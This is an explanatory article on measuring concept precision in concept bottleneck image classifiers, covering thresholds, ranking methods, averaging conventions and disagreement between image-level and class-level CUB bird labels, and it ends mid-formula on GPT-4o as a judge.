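# Concept precision in concept bottleneck models, and why it can be low when accuracy is high

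## How a concept bottleneck model explains its predictions

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that works in two steps. It first scores an input for a list of named features, called concepts, such as "red wing" or "hooked bill", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. The layer that holds the scores is called the bottleneck because all the information used to predict the class has to pass through it. Researchers build CBMs because an ordinary deep network computes a label from pixels through internal values that people can't interpret, whereas a CBM provides a list of concepts with every prediction. Concept precision is the share of the concepts a model predicts to be present that really are present, and it can be low even when the model classifies very accurately.

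The idea of predicting features first is older than the name "concept bottleneck model" (CBM). Researchers built such classifiers for faces and animals in 2009, but end-to-end neural networks, which predict the label directly from pixels, later became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design by taking an ordinary network, resizing one layer to have exactly one unit per concept, and adding a training penalty for each unit that disagrees with its concept's label. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on CBMs, more than 80% of which deal only with images.

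### From photograph to species

The bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used have become a common test for CBMs. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (CUB), by Wah, Branson and colleagues, describes 11,788 photographs of 200 species, collected from Flickr, and 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups. Belly colour, for instance, is a group of 15 attributes, one for each option. Paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk marked the attributes for every image, sometimes incorrectly. Koh and colleagues kept 112 of the 312 attributes as concepts.

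Take a CUB photograph of a Red-headed Woodpecker. A deep network, g, turns the pixels x into k numbers, one score for each concept: so much for "a red head", so much for "a rosy breast", and so on down the list. A second and much simpler function, f, turns the k scores into a species. The whole model is

ŷ = f(g(x))

where ŷ is the predicted species. Task accuracy is the share of inputs for which ŷ is the right class. It depends on the output of f and on nothing else, so the concept scores in the middle affect it only through the species they lead to.

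In most CBMs f is a single linear layer. Each species y has one weight w(y, j) for each concept j and a constant b(y), and its total is

s(y) = b(y) + w(y, 1)·c(1) + … + w(y, k)·c(k)

where c(j) is the score of concept j. The species with the highest total wins. Since the total is a plain sum, each concept's share of it is easy to read off: the contribution of concept j to species y is w(y, j)·c(j), its weight times its score. Sort the contributions by size, draw the largest as bars, and that is the explanation a user sees.

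Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, display their results this way. They first standardise every concept score, so that across the training images it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One of their examples is a Red-headed Woodpecker from CUB, for which the longest bar reads "a red head". Another bar reads "NOT a rosy breast". The arithmetic behind such a display might run as follows, with numbers invented for illustration:

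| Concept | Score | Weight, Red-headed Woodpecker | Contribution | Weight, Purple Finch | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a red head | 2.5 | 0.9 | +2.25 | 0.5 | +1.25 |
| black and white wings | 1.5 | 0.6 | +0.90 | −0.2 | −0.30 |
| a rosy breast | −0.8 | −0.4 | +0.32 | 0.9 | −0.72 |
| Sum | | | +3.47 | | +0.23 |

With equal constants, the woodpecker wins by a wide margin. The "NOT" bar comes from the third row, where multiplying a negative score by a negative weight gives a positive product, so a low score for "a rosy breast" counts in favour of the woodpecker. A standardised score below zero only means that the concept scored lower on this image than on the average training image, though readers will naturally take "NOT a rosy breast" to mean that the breast is not rosy.

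Oikarinen and colleagues train the linear layer to set most of its weights to zero so that an explanation can fit in a bar chart. This leaves 25 to 35 concepts with any influence on a given class. The model in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) also standardises its concept scores and feeds them to a linear classifier, but its classifier is dense, so every concept can have some weight for every class.

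The explanation describes f exactly, since the contributions and the constant add up to the total that determined the species, but it doesn't explain g. Oikarinen and colleagues concede that the network below the bottleneck "is mostly a black box". If that network gave "a red head" a score of 2.5 for a bird whose head is behind a branch, the bar would be just as long.

### Training, and what a score can hold

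Koh and colleagues compared three ways to fit the two functions. Independent training fits g to predict the concept labels from images, and separately fits f to predict the class from the true concept labels. Sequential training fits g first, then holds it fixed and fits f to predict the class from g's scores. Joint training fits g and f together, and a number λ sets the weight of concept errors relative to class errors.

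On CUB the joint model put 19.9% of test birds in the wrong species, against 24.0% for independent and 24.3% for sequential training. A standard network of the same kind, with no concept labels to satisfy, got 17.5% wrong. So the bottleneck cost some accuracy, and joint training, which lets the concept scores shift to suit the task, won most of it back. (All these networks had their first training on the general image collection ImageNet. Caltech, which hosts CUB, warns that the two collections share some photographs, so the error rates may be a little flattering.)

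The kind of number that passes through the bottleneck can also affect the model's accuracy. A hard concept score is either 0 (absent) or 1 (present). A soft score is continuous and may be a probability or a logit, the unbounded number that a network produces before a squashing function turns it into a probability. Koh and colleagues passed logits to f in their sequential and joint models. When the joint model passed probabilities instead, its error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

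Knab and colleagues found that most CBMs use soft scores. A practical reason is that models with hard scores are difficult to train and often classify worse, as Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) report in *CBM-Bench*. They also found that soft scores carry more information about the class than the concept names express, a problem called leakage. A smaller drawback is that a soft score, such as 0.4 for "a red head", doesn't mean that the head is red or that it isn't until somebody picks a cut-off.

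### Where the concepts come from

Koh and colleagues needed training data in which people had labelled the concepts. Crowd workers had labelled the attributes in CUB, and radiologists had assessed bone spurs and narrowed joints for the other task, grading arthritis in knee x-rays. Such labels are expensive, and most image collections have none.

Vision-language models can avoid this expense. CLIP, the one that CBM designers use most, maps images and text to vectors in the same space, and the dot product of two vectors measures how well an image matches a phrase. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) built a CBM that uses this number alone as the score for each concept. To get the concepts, they had the language model GPT-3 write 500 sentences about each class, cut the sentences into short phrases such as "brown head with white stripes", and selected a varied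 set of phrases that distinguished the classes. g needed no training for the task, so only the linear layer on top was trained.

Oikarinen and colleagues also took concept names from GPT-3, by asking it for the most important features for recognising each class. They used CLIP's scores differently, training a new layer on top of an existing image network to produce scores that rise and fall with CLIP's. On CUB, their model classified 74.3% of the birds correctly, against 76.7% for an ordinary network, without using any of the 312 attributes. "To make sure our concepts are truthful", they discarded any concept whose learned scores tracked CLIP's too loosely on held-out images. But this only checks the scores against CLIP's, so if CLIP matches "a red head" to woodpeckers in general, including those with their heads out of view, a unit that does the same will pass.

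*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct route, in which the designer asks a vision-language model whether a concept is in the image and records a yes or a no. One such design uses a detector that also returns a box around each concept it detects, which helps filter out poor detections. Whichever route the designer takes, the result is a VLM-based CBM, in which the designer has a list of concept names and a second model replaces the human annotator.

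Other designers replace the list of names with free text. In a text bottleneck, one model describes the image and a classifier predicts the class from that description. In an early example, *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks* (2018), Bucher, Herbin and Jurie used generated descriptions in place of images for image retrieval and multi-label classification. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) is a recent example.

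Udo and Koshinaka (2024), in *Reading Is Believing*, show how completely the predicted class depends on the words. They ran several captioning programs on photographs of disasters and trained the language model BERT to name the type of disaster from the caption. For one photograph of a hurricane at sea, BLIP's caption described an oil rig on a foggy day, and the classifier predicted "not disaster". The caption from its successor, BLIP-2, described a large wave crashing over the ocean, and the classifier predicted "hurricane". Across the test set, BLIP-2 captions gave 78.1% accuracy. The richest text they tried, a caption followed by a long string of phrases that CLIP had matched to the image, gave 85.1%, slightly above the best classifier that used the pixels (84.2%). Those strings often included phrases unrelated to the photograph, such as "movie poster".

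Training the text for the classification task makes it a worse description of the image. In *Seeing in Words*, Saifullah, Wen and colleagues (2023) tuned a captioner so that a linear classifier could recognise ImageNet classes from its words. Accuracy rose from 42.8% with ordinary captions to 67.1%, but the text for a photograph of a trombone became little more than "musician" and "trombone" repeated. For a photograph labelled "lab coat", the ordinary caption described three people in a lab, while the tuned text was mostly "oyster" and "aquarium". In *Explanation Bottleneck Models*, Yamaguchi and Nishida (2024) also train the text through the classification task, but they penalise the text generator for diverging from a frozen copy of the original generator. This keeps the sentences fluent but doesn't ensure that they are true.

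### Inspection and correction

CBMs are meant to let a person inspect the concepts behind a prediction and correct them. The person can change a wrong score and run f again to get a new prediction without retraining.

Correcting concept values can work well. Oikarinen and colleagues' model labelled an ImageNet photograph of a strainer as a "poke bonnet", a type of hat. When they changed the score for the concept "a hat" from 2.70 to zero, the prediction changed to "strainer". Koh and colleagues tested correction on a larger scale by simulating an expert who always knows the true concept values. On the knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the model's typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. On CUB, they corrected whole groups of concepts at once, reasoning that someone who can see the wing can name its colour. Accuracy improved there too,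 but a large improvement required correcting several groups.

They also found a case where replacing the predicted concept scores with the true values made predictions slightly worse. This happened with a joint model trained on the x-rays with a very small λ, so that errors on the concepts added almost nothing to its training loss. The units still had the concepts' names, but f had learned to use them for something else. Koh and colleagues therefore say that interventions are only as valid as the match between predicted and true concepts. Inspection seems to need that match at least as much, because a user who reads "a red head" under a photograph takes it as a statement about the bird.

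Alshami and colleagues note that researchers still judge most CBMs by task accuracy and by concept accuracy, the share of concept predictions that match the labels. Task accuracy doesn't show whether the displayed concepts are true, because the model can predict the right species even when the listed concepts are wrong. A user can check the list for a single woodpecker by looking at the picture, but checking thousands of photographs with a hundred or more concepts each requires deciding what to compare the lists with and which mistakes to count.

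## What concept precision measures

Concept precision counts one kind of mistake: reporting a concept that isn't there. The concepts that a model reports as present are its active concepts, and for a single image the measure is

precision = active concepts that are present / all active concepts

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, write this with two lists of zeros and ones. For image i and concept m, z(i, m) is 1 if the model reports the concept, and g(i, m) is 1 if an annotator marked it as present. The product of the two is 1 only when both are 1, so

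precision(i) = Σ z(i, m)·g(i, m) / Σ z(i, m)

where both sums run over all the concepts. The precision for a dataset is usually the average of precision(i) over its images. The formula is simple, but the number that comes out of it depends a good deal on how one decides which concepts are active and how one takes the average.

### A worked example

Suppose a CUB photograph has 30 of the 312 attributes present, which is realistic given that Panousis and Marcos show CUB photographs with 28 to 34. Most attributes are absent because they come in groups of alternatives, and a bird usually has only one or two from each group. Suppose also that the model activates 14 attributes and 7 of them are right.

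| | Present | Absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Not active | 23 | 275 | 298 |
| Total | 30 | 282 | 312 |

Precision is 7/14, or 0.50. Concept recall, the share of the present attributes that the model reports, is 7/30, or 0.23. Binary concept accuracy, the share of all 312 decisions that match the labels, is (7 + 275)/312, or 90.4%.

A model that reports nothing at all also gets 90.4%, because it is right about the 282 absent attributes. Starting from an empty list, each correct concept that a model adds gains it one match and each wrong one loses it one. For a model with A active concepts and precision p on this photograph,

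binary accuracy = (282 + A(2p − 1)) / 312

When p is 0.50, the second term is zero. When p is lower, the model would be more accurate if it predicted every concept absent. Because A is small compared with 312, even a large change in precision barely changes accuracy. If only 2 of the 14 concepts predicted present are correct, precision drops to 0.14 but accuracy drops only to 87.2%. Panousis and Marcos observed the same pattern in trained models, two of which had binary accuracies of 87.1% and 90.2% but precisions of 0.18 and 0.54.

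Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023), in *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models*, had already called binary accuracy "quite misleading" for this reason. Their model matched 81% of the annotations of individual CUB photographs, but an empty list would match about 90%. They proposed the Jaccard index instead, which leaves out concepts that are both inactive and absent. It divides the number of correct active concepts by the number of concepts that are active, present or both. In the worked example that is 7/37, or 0.19, and their model scored 0.176.

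Like recall, the Jaccard index has the drawback of scoring an explanation lower for being short. Suppose a second model is given the same photograph and reports five attributes, all present. Its precision is 1.0, but its recall and Jaccard index are both 0.17, and the Jaccard index is slightly below that of the model whose list was half wrong. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, also ranks the second model lower (0.29 against 0.32).

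It seems wrong to penalize an explanation for leaving out features that are present. A birdwatcher who says "it has a red head and black and white wings" has explained the identification without going through 28 other features. Panousis and Marcos chose precision because it allows descriptions that are "informative but non-comprehensive". Recall still matters when omissions are dangerous. A model that grades knee x-rays could have perfect precision without ever mentioning a visible bone spur, which a radiologist would want to know about.

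### What counts as a low score

A precision of 0.50 means that half of the attributes the model predicts are wrong, but this is still much better than guessing. Each attribute picked at random would have a 30 in 312 chance of being right, so expected precision would be about 0.10 however many were picked. Predicting every attribute gives the same figure. Panousis and Marcos came close to this with a cut-off so low that about 96% of the attributes were active, and precision was 0.106.

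A low score should be compared with this base rate. On CUB's full list, 0.50 is about five times as good as chance, while 0.18 is not quite twice as good. The base rate differs between datasets and even between images. SUN, a dataset of scene photographs, has 102 attributes. Panousis and Marcos show a picture of chaparral with 13 of them present, or a base rate of 0.13, and one of a natural history museum with 5, or 0.05.

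It also depends on which concepts the designer keeps. Koh and colleagues shortened their CUB list partly by dropping attributes typical of very few species. This raises the average chance that a random pick is right, so the same precision is a weaker result on the short list than on the long one.

### Choosing the active concepts

With soft scores, precision depends on the threshold above which a concept counts as active. Panousis and Marcos trained a predictor on CUB's human labels, with scores between 0 and 1, and varied the threshold. At each setting, they retrained the final layer to predict the species from only the active concepts.

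| Threshold | Active concepts per image | Precision | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 298 | 0.11 | 81.1% |
| 0.01 | 162 | 0.19 | 81.1% |
| 0.1 | 75 | 0.35 | 79.3% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.65 | 61.7% |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.88 | 15.4% |

Every row uses the same concept predictor, and changing the threshold alone raises precision from chance level to 0.88. Precision therefore means very little when it is reported without its threshold, or when it is compared between two models that mark very different numbers of concepts as present.

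There is no agreed way to set the threshold. Panousis, Ienco and Marcos used 0.05, counting a concept as active if the model gave it more than a 5% chance of being relevant. In the later paper, Panousis and Marcos chose the threshold with the highest Clarity, their combined score, which also includes task accuracy and the share of inactive concepts. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) set a separate threshold for each concept using held-out images. This makes sense where a score of 0.3 is high for one concept and ordinary for another, but it requires some labelled images for tuning.

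The alternative is to list a fixed number of concepts, the k with the highest scores. For Panousis and Marcos's predictor, precision was 0.80 with k = 4, 0.55 with k = 32 and 0.38 with k = 64. Part of that decline would occur even if the model ranked every attribute perfectly. If only 30 attributes are present, a list of 64 can't have a precision above 30/64, or 0.47. For the museum photograph, with 5 attributes present, a list of 32 could reach 0.16 at most. A fixed k makes models easier to compare, but it requires a list of k concepts even when fewer than k are present.

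### Ranking by score or by contribution

A high score doesn't guarantee that a concept had much to do with the prediction, since the final layer may give it a weight near zero. Several researchers therefore select concepts by their contribution, the weight times the score. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, do this in their concept existence metric. They rank an image's concepts by contribution to the predicted class, take the first l, and calculate

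concept existence = (number of the first l concepts that are present) / l

which is precision for a fixed-length list.

They applied it to a post-hoc CBM, a design that adds concepts to a network after its training is over. For each concept, the designer collects images that show it and images that don't, about a hundred of each, and finds the direction in the network's internal values that best separates the two sets. The score of a new image depends on how far it lies along that direction. For one photograph of an American Redstart, the five most important concepts were "white throat", "white back", "plain head", "black throat" and "mainly white". Only "plain head" and "black throat" were in the ground truth, so the metric is 0 for l = 1 and 0.40 for l = 5. (The model also gave the bird two throats of different colours.)

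Aysel and colleagues then compared three ways of ranking on the whole CUB test set, with the list of 112 concepts. The table gives the percentage of top-ranked concepts that were present:

| Concepts ranked by | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 84.3 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| Contribution | 49.3 | 44.3 | 41.2 |
| Weight | 39.2 | 37.9 | 37.1 |

With the same model and labels, the choice of ranking changes the top concept's precision by 35 percentage points. Ranking by weight does worst, as expected, since the weights don't depend on the photograph and every image assigned to a species gets the same list. Aysel and colleagues prefer contribution to score because the scores don't determine the class by themselves. A user who asks why the model chose a species wants the concepts that contributed most to its total, and these were present only about half the time. Even among correctly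 classified images, the top concept was present in 55.4%.

Ranking concepts by contribution may account for some of the gap, because a concept can rank high when its score is negative, like the "NOT a rosy breast" bar for the Red-headed Woodpecker. If "a rosy breast" ranks among the top concepts for that reason, and the breast isn't rosy, the metric records an error although the model was right. Post-hoc CBMs can also produce negative scores. The same problem affects the designs that Panousis and Marcos convert to lists by contribution, since they count a concept as active whenever the absolute value of its contribution passes a threshold. A fairer metric would count a concept with a low score as correct if the ground truth marks it absent, or leave such concepts out.

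*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also takes the top k concepts by contribution, but uses GPT-4o to judge whether each one is in the image.

### Averaging over images

Suppose a model reports 2 concepts for one photograph, both correct, and 20 for another, 5 of them correct. The two precisions are 1.0 and 0.25, and their average is 0.63. Pooling the reported concepts gives 7 correct out of 22, or 0.32, which is the chance that a randomly chosen reported concept is correct. The average weights every photograph equally, while pooling gives more weight to photographs with more reported concepts. Panousis and Marcos use the average, which suits a user who reads one explanation at a time. The two figures are equal if the model reports the same number of concepts for every photograph.

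Precision can also be calculated separately for each concept. For "a red head", it is the share of images that show one among all those for which the model predicts one. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) calculates precision in this way. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses another model's internal values as a long list of units, most of them inactive for any given input. The units have no names, so the paper pairs each human attribute with the unit that has the highest F1 for it. Precision by concept helps identify the concepts that the model often predicts wrongly. It can differ a lot from precision by image, because the average over concepts gives a rare concept that the model nearly always gets wrong the same weight as a common one that it gets right.

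When a model reports no concepts for an image, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Panousis and Marcos score such images as 0. They argue that counting only the other images would inflate the result. The paper on sparse autoencoders adds a tiny constant to the denominator, which also gives 0 for a unit that never activates. *Exploiting random projections and sparsity with random forests and gradient boosting methods* (2017) follows the opposite convention, under which a classifier can get perfect precision by predicting that every case is negative. This has some logic, since an empty list contains no false items, but it would let a CBM score perfectly without explaining anything.

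The convention of scoring images with no active concepts as 0 matters most at strict thresholds. Sparse-CBM, one of the designs Panousis and Marcos tested, had a precision of about 0.10 at most settings and 0.02 at the strictest. At that setting it had only about 0.19 active concepts per image, so at least about four fifths of the images had none and scored 0. For the average to reach even 0.02, precision on the remaining images must have been at least 0.11. That is no worse than the precision at most other settings, so the zeros explain the whole drop. It would help if researchers reported the share of images with no active concepts alongside precision, so that readers could tell whether a low score came from empty lists or wrong concepts.

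### AUC and mean average precision

Two other common measures use the whole ranking of scores, so they need no threshold. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) for "a red head" is the probability that a randomly chosen photograph with a red head scores higher for that concept than a randomly chosen photograph without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Debole and colleagues average AUC over all concepts. They avoid plain accuracy because it is unsuitable for rare concepts. AUC also works for models that produce similarity scores as well as for those that produce a yes or a no.

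AUC can be high even when most reports of a rare concept are false. Suppose 20 of 1,000 bird photographs show a red head, and a model gives a high score to 18 of those 20, a high score to 49 of the other 980, and a low score to the rest. Its AUC is 0.925. The model would report a red head in 67 photographs, but only 18 of them show one, so its precision is 0.27. Precision is low because birds without red heads are so common here that a false alarm rate of just 5% produces more false reports than correct ones.

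Mean average precision (mAP) is more sensitive to this. For each concept, the images are ranked by score. At each image that has the concept, precision is calculated over the images ranked so far, and the average precision is the mean of these values. If two of five images show a red head and they rank first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. The mAP is the mean over all concepts. *Recognizing Part Attributes with Insufficient Data* (2019) uses average precision as its main measure because absent attributes far outnumber present ones in CUB. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5 but an average precision near the concept's base rate, so an mAP of 0.16 on CUB isn't far above chance. Panousis and Marcos got that mAP and an AUC of 0.54 from CLIP's scores. Their trained predictor had an mAP of 0.61 and an AUC of 0.88.

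Calculated this way, both measures compare images on a single concept, so they don't evaluate the explanation a user sees, which is a list that ranks different concepts for one image. Adding 10 to a model's score for "a red head" on every photograph doesn't change the order of the photographs, so AUC and mAP stay the same. But "a red head" may now be at the top of the list for every bird, including the gulls, and precision by image would fall.

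### How a model can game it

A model can easily get high precision by reporting only attributes that most birds have. Suppose that 85% of the birds in a dataset have black eyes, and a model reports "black eyes" and nothing else for every photograph. Its precision is 0.85, far higher than that of the model in the worked example, but its recall is only about 0.03 if each photograph has about 30 attributes. Its explanations are also identical, so they can't help distinguish one bird from another. If the final layer received only this attribute, it would predict the same species every time and be right for about 1 photograph in 200 on a test set with 200 equally represented species. Reporting task accuracy alongside precision would reveal this problem.

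Padding the list with very common attributes is harder to notice. If the model in the worked example adds three to its list of 14, and all three are present, it has 10 right out of 17 and precision rises from 0.50 to 0.59. Task accuracy needn't change, because the final layer can give the extra concepts a weight of zero. Random picking is too easy a baseline to catch this. A stricter baseline is a fixed list of the most common attributes, the same length as the model's own list and used for every photograph. A model that doesn't beat it may have learned little more than which attributes are common. Ranking concepts by contribution also removes the padding, because those with zero weight drop to the bottom of the list.

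Precision also doesn't depend on how the model arrived at a correct concept. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that when all images of a species share one set of labels, a model that recognises the species can look the concepts up and reach 100% concept accuracy without inspecting them in the image. The same lookup would give it a precision of 1.0. Aysel and colleagues describe their metrics as sanity checks that don't directly measure how useful an explanation is.

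## What counts as ground truth

Precision compares a model's active concepts with a reference, so mistakes in the reference change the score. If the labels for a photograph wrongly leave out "a red head", a model that correctly activates that concept gets a lower precision score. The reference may be a set of human labels, another model's output or, in some work on text bottlenecks, a written description of the image. CUB has two sets of human labels, one for individual photographs and one for whole species, and they differ often enough to reverse the ranking of two models.

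### How people labelled the birds

Wah and colleagues took their attributes from an online tool for identifying birds and turned the 28 groups into 28 questions. For each photograph, a crowd worker chose the belly colour, the bill shape and so on, and rated each answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", or marked the part as not visible. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) points out that one rating covers a whole group. A worker who was sure that a belly was either red or reddish-brown, but not which, could not record that.

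Only one worker answered the attribute questions for each photograph, while five marked the position of each body part, and the dataset uses the median position. Wah and colleagues warned that attributes and part positions are open to "a larger degree of annotation error and user subjectivity" than species labels. The workers weren't bird experts, and many of the answer options are similar. For example, Koh and colleagues describe a species whose belly some workers called red and others called rufous (reddish-brown).

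Collins and colleagues had people relabel CUB photographs by giving a probability to every option in a group, such as belly color. A belly might be labeled 70% red and 30% rufous. A model that reports "rufous belly" could then get partial credit, whereas under the original labels it would be either right or wrong.

### From photographs to species

Koh and colleagues dealt with the noise by majority vote. If workers marked black wings in more than 50% of the crow photographs, every crow photograph got the label "black wings", including those whose own worker had chosen something else. The labels are therefore class-level, meaning they are identical for every photograph of a species. Koh and colleagues then kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least 10 species after the vote. Researchers still use these attributes, even in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which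 is about the effect of noisy concept labels.

Most species have about 60 photographs, so the vote pools dozens of answers and occasional mistakes largely cancel out. But it also removes true differences between birds of the same species. If 60% of a species' photographs show an attribute, the class-level label marks it as present in all of them, which is wrong for the other 40%. Similar options can also split the vote. If 45% of workers call a belly red and 45% call it rufous, neither colour passes 50%, and the species gets neither label.

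Wah and colleagues also provide a file with the percentage of the time that people saw each attribute in each species. It preserves the difference between 51% and 99%, which is lost when a majority vote gives both the same label.

### How often the labels disagree

Saralajew and colleagues compared the image-level and class-level labels on all the photographs and all 112 concepts, and found that they agreed on about 82% of image-concept pairs. When they kept only the pairs that workers had marked "definitely", about 55% of the total, agreement rose only to 84%. They conclude that the mismatch is structural and doesn't come mainly from unsure workers.

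Worker error is one of the three identified sources of disagreement, and the certainty ratings can't rule it out because a worker can be confidently wrong. A worker who is certain that a belly is rufous also still disagrees with a class-level label of red.

Class-level labels can also describe parts that are not visible in the image. A bird's legs may be behind a branch, or its tail outside the frame, but the label still includes their colour. Saralajew and colleagues found lower agreement for attributes that are hard to see, such as the details of wings and tails, than for overall colour and size.

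Birds of the same species can also differ, for instance by sex or age. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) gives the example of Black Terns in CUB. Most have black underparts, so the vote labels the underparts black even for the birds whose underparts are white.

Worker error affects the image-level labels directly. Saralajew and colleagues show a photograph in which only the bird's head is visible, yet the worker marked attributes of its body and tail.

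An agreement of 82% is less good than it sounds because, as with binary accuracy, much of it comes from concepts that both the worker and the class-level labels mark as absent. A disagreement rate of 18% over 112 concepts is about 20 concepts per photograph. In 64–65% of disagreements, the worker saw a concept that the class-level label marks as absent. So in each photograph, about 13 concepts are marked present only by the worker and about 7 only by the class-level labels.

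Suppose the worker marked 30 of the 112 concepts, a high estimate because 30 is a typical count for the full list of 312. The two versions then share 17 concepts, and the class-level list has 24. A model that reproduced the worker's answers exactly would have a precision of 17/30, or 0.57, against the class-level labels. A model that reproduced the class-level list would have a precision of 17/24, or 0.71, against the worker's answers. These are rough estimates from averages, but they suggest the choice of labels can matter as much as the choice of model.

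### One photograph, two scores

Take a photograph of a Black Tern with white underparts, standing in grass that hides its legs. Suppose that a model reports eight concepts, and that the worker made one debatable choice, picking "tapered wings" over the similar option "pointed wings". The labels here are invented for illustration:

| Active concept | Visible in the photograph | Image-level label | Class-level label |
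|---|---|---|---|
| black bill | yes | present | present |
| black eyes | yes | present | present |
| solid belly pattern | yes | present | present |
| white throat | yes | present | absent |
| white breast | yes | present | absent |
| white belly | yes | present | absent |
| pointed wings | yes | absent | present |
| black legs | no | absent | present |
| **Precision** | **0.88** | **0.75** | **0.63** |

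The model's predictions matched the bird well except for the legs, which weren't visible in the image. Under the image-level labels, one correct prediction counts as wrong because of the worker's choice. Under the class-level labels, three correct predictions count as wrong because this tern is unusual, and the prediction about the legs counts as correct.

Suppose a second model reports the same list but with a black throat, breast and belly. This list fits a typical Black Tern but not this one. The model's precision is 0.38 against the image-level labels but 1.0 against the class-level labels, so it scores higher than the first model on the labels that most CBM researchers use.

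Class-level labels can also teach a model to make this mistake. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* found that the model correctly identified Black Terns with white underparts when it predicted black underparts. When the concept values matched the actual bird, the model could predict the wrong species, because its final layer had learned from labels that give every Black Tern black underparts.

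"Absent" can mean that the bird lacks a feature or that the feature is out of view, as with the hidden legs. When Koh and colleagues simulated an expert correcting concepts, they set every concept on a hidden part to zero. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* tested this practice on photographs for which the model already had every concept right, so the corrections should have changed nothing. Instead, the share of photographs assigned the wrong species rose to more than seven times its starting value. A zero for "black wings" counts as evidence against a species with black wings, even when the wings are out of view.

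Leaving out concepts on hidden parts would avoid the problem, and CUB records which parts are visible. The first model would then have 6 of 7 concepts right on the image-level labels, a precision of 0.86. Whether that is fairer depends on the explanation's purpose. A user who wants to know what the model detected in the image should probably count "black legs" as an error.

Expert labels have gaps of this kind too. In the knee x-ray data that Koh and colleagues used, radiologists graded most features only for patients who had shown arthritis in at least one knee. Koh and colleagues set those features to zero for all other patients. If a model correctly reported a small bone spur in one of those other patients, the report would count as a false positive and lower the model's precision.

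### Looking the concepts up

Class-level labels allow the lookup described earlier, in which a classifier identifies the species and the model copies that species' concepts from a table with one row per species. The model could recognise a tern by its head and then output the correct leg colour from the table.

The lookup still scores well when the classifier makes mistakes. If it names the right species in a share a of photographs, and the rows of confused species have a share o of their concepts in common, then

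precision = a + (1 − a)·o

With 75% task accuracy and an overlap of 0.6, precision is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6, or 0.90. The overlap is likely to be large, because species that a classifier confuses tend to look alike. So with this shortcut, high concept precision comes from high task accuracy and isn't separate evidence that the concepts are right.

A network can learn the table without a designer building it in. Training on class-level labels rewards any method of reproducing them, and recognising the species is often easier than finding a small or hidden part. Hard concept scores do not prevent this, as Saralajew and colleagues note, because a row of zeros and ones can identify a species by itself.

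They argue that a model that follows the evidence in each image would match only about 82% of the class-level labels, and that much higher figures must come from cues to the species. A standard CBM they trained on class-level labels matched 94.6% of those labels but only 81.1% of the image-level ones. A model could somewhat exceed 82% without using species cues, because some disagreements between the two sets of labels are worker errors that a more accurate model would avoid. It couldn't do this when the attribute is out of view, as when a bird's legs are hidden and the label gives their colour.

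The lookup works less well with image-level labels, because two terns can have different labels. It can still work, since attributes typical of a species are present in most of its photographs. In the rough estimate above, copying the class-level list gave a precision of 0.71. Image-level labels are noisy, but they are the better reference for precision on individual images because they describe the photograph the model was given.

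### When a model is the judge

Most image collections have no attribute labels, and the concept names that GPT-3 or GPT-4o generates for a CBM don't match CUB's attribute list. Jeon and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o, which accepts both images and text, as the judge. They sampled 1,000 images from each of four datasets: CUB, the animal classes of ImageNet, Stanford Cars (photographs of car models) and Fitzpatrick17k (photographs of skin diseases). For each image, they gave GPT-4o the 10 concepts that contributed most to the prediction, or 5 for the ImageNet animals. Precision is the share of these concepts that GPT-4o accepted.

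They included only concepts with positive contributions and removed those with negative scores. This prevents the error described earlier, in which a concept counts as active because its low score supports the prediction.

Jeon and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to "avoid being strict" and to accept partial matches. A mostly white tail with a little grey counts as "solid white", and a greyish-brown bird counts as having both grey and brown feathers. If unsure, GPT-4o is to "err on the side of considering the concept present." It also has to explain its answers, check that it was lenient enough, and revise them if it wasn't. Jeon and colleagues chose this wording to make the answers less random.

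They compared their own locality-aware model, which they trained to base each concept on the relevant part of the image, with three other CBMs. Each cell gives precision, with task accuracy in brackets, both in percent:

| Model | CUB | ImageNet animals | Stanford Cars | Fitzpatrick17k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oikarinen and colleagues' model | 44.7 (73.2) | 57.8 (83.6) | 59.3 (70.2) | 46.8 (47.7) |
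| Yang and colleagues' model | 72.8 (73.1) | 64.2 (79.8) | 64.9 (71.3) | 48.7 (38.5) |
| VLG-CBM, trained with an object detector | 68.2 (76.5) | 75.7 (84.2) | 68.9 (81.3) | 50.5 (51.7) |
| Locality-aware model | 76.6 (75.2) | 76.1 (83.6) | 65.5 (79.3) | 53.3 (50.2) |

The lenient instruction pushes all the precision figures up. Suppose that the judge accepts a share s of the concepts that are present and a share f of those that are absent. If the true precision is p, the measured precision is

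m = s·p + f·(1 − p)

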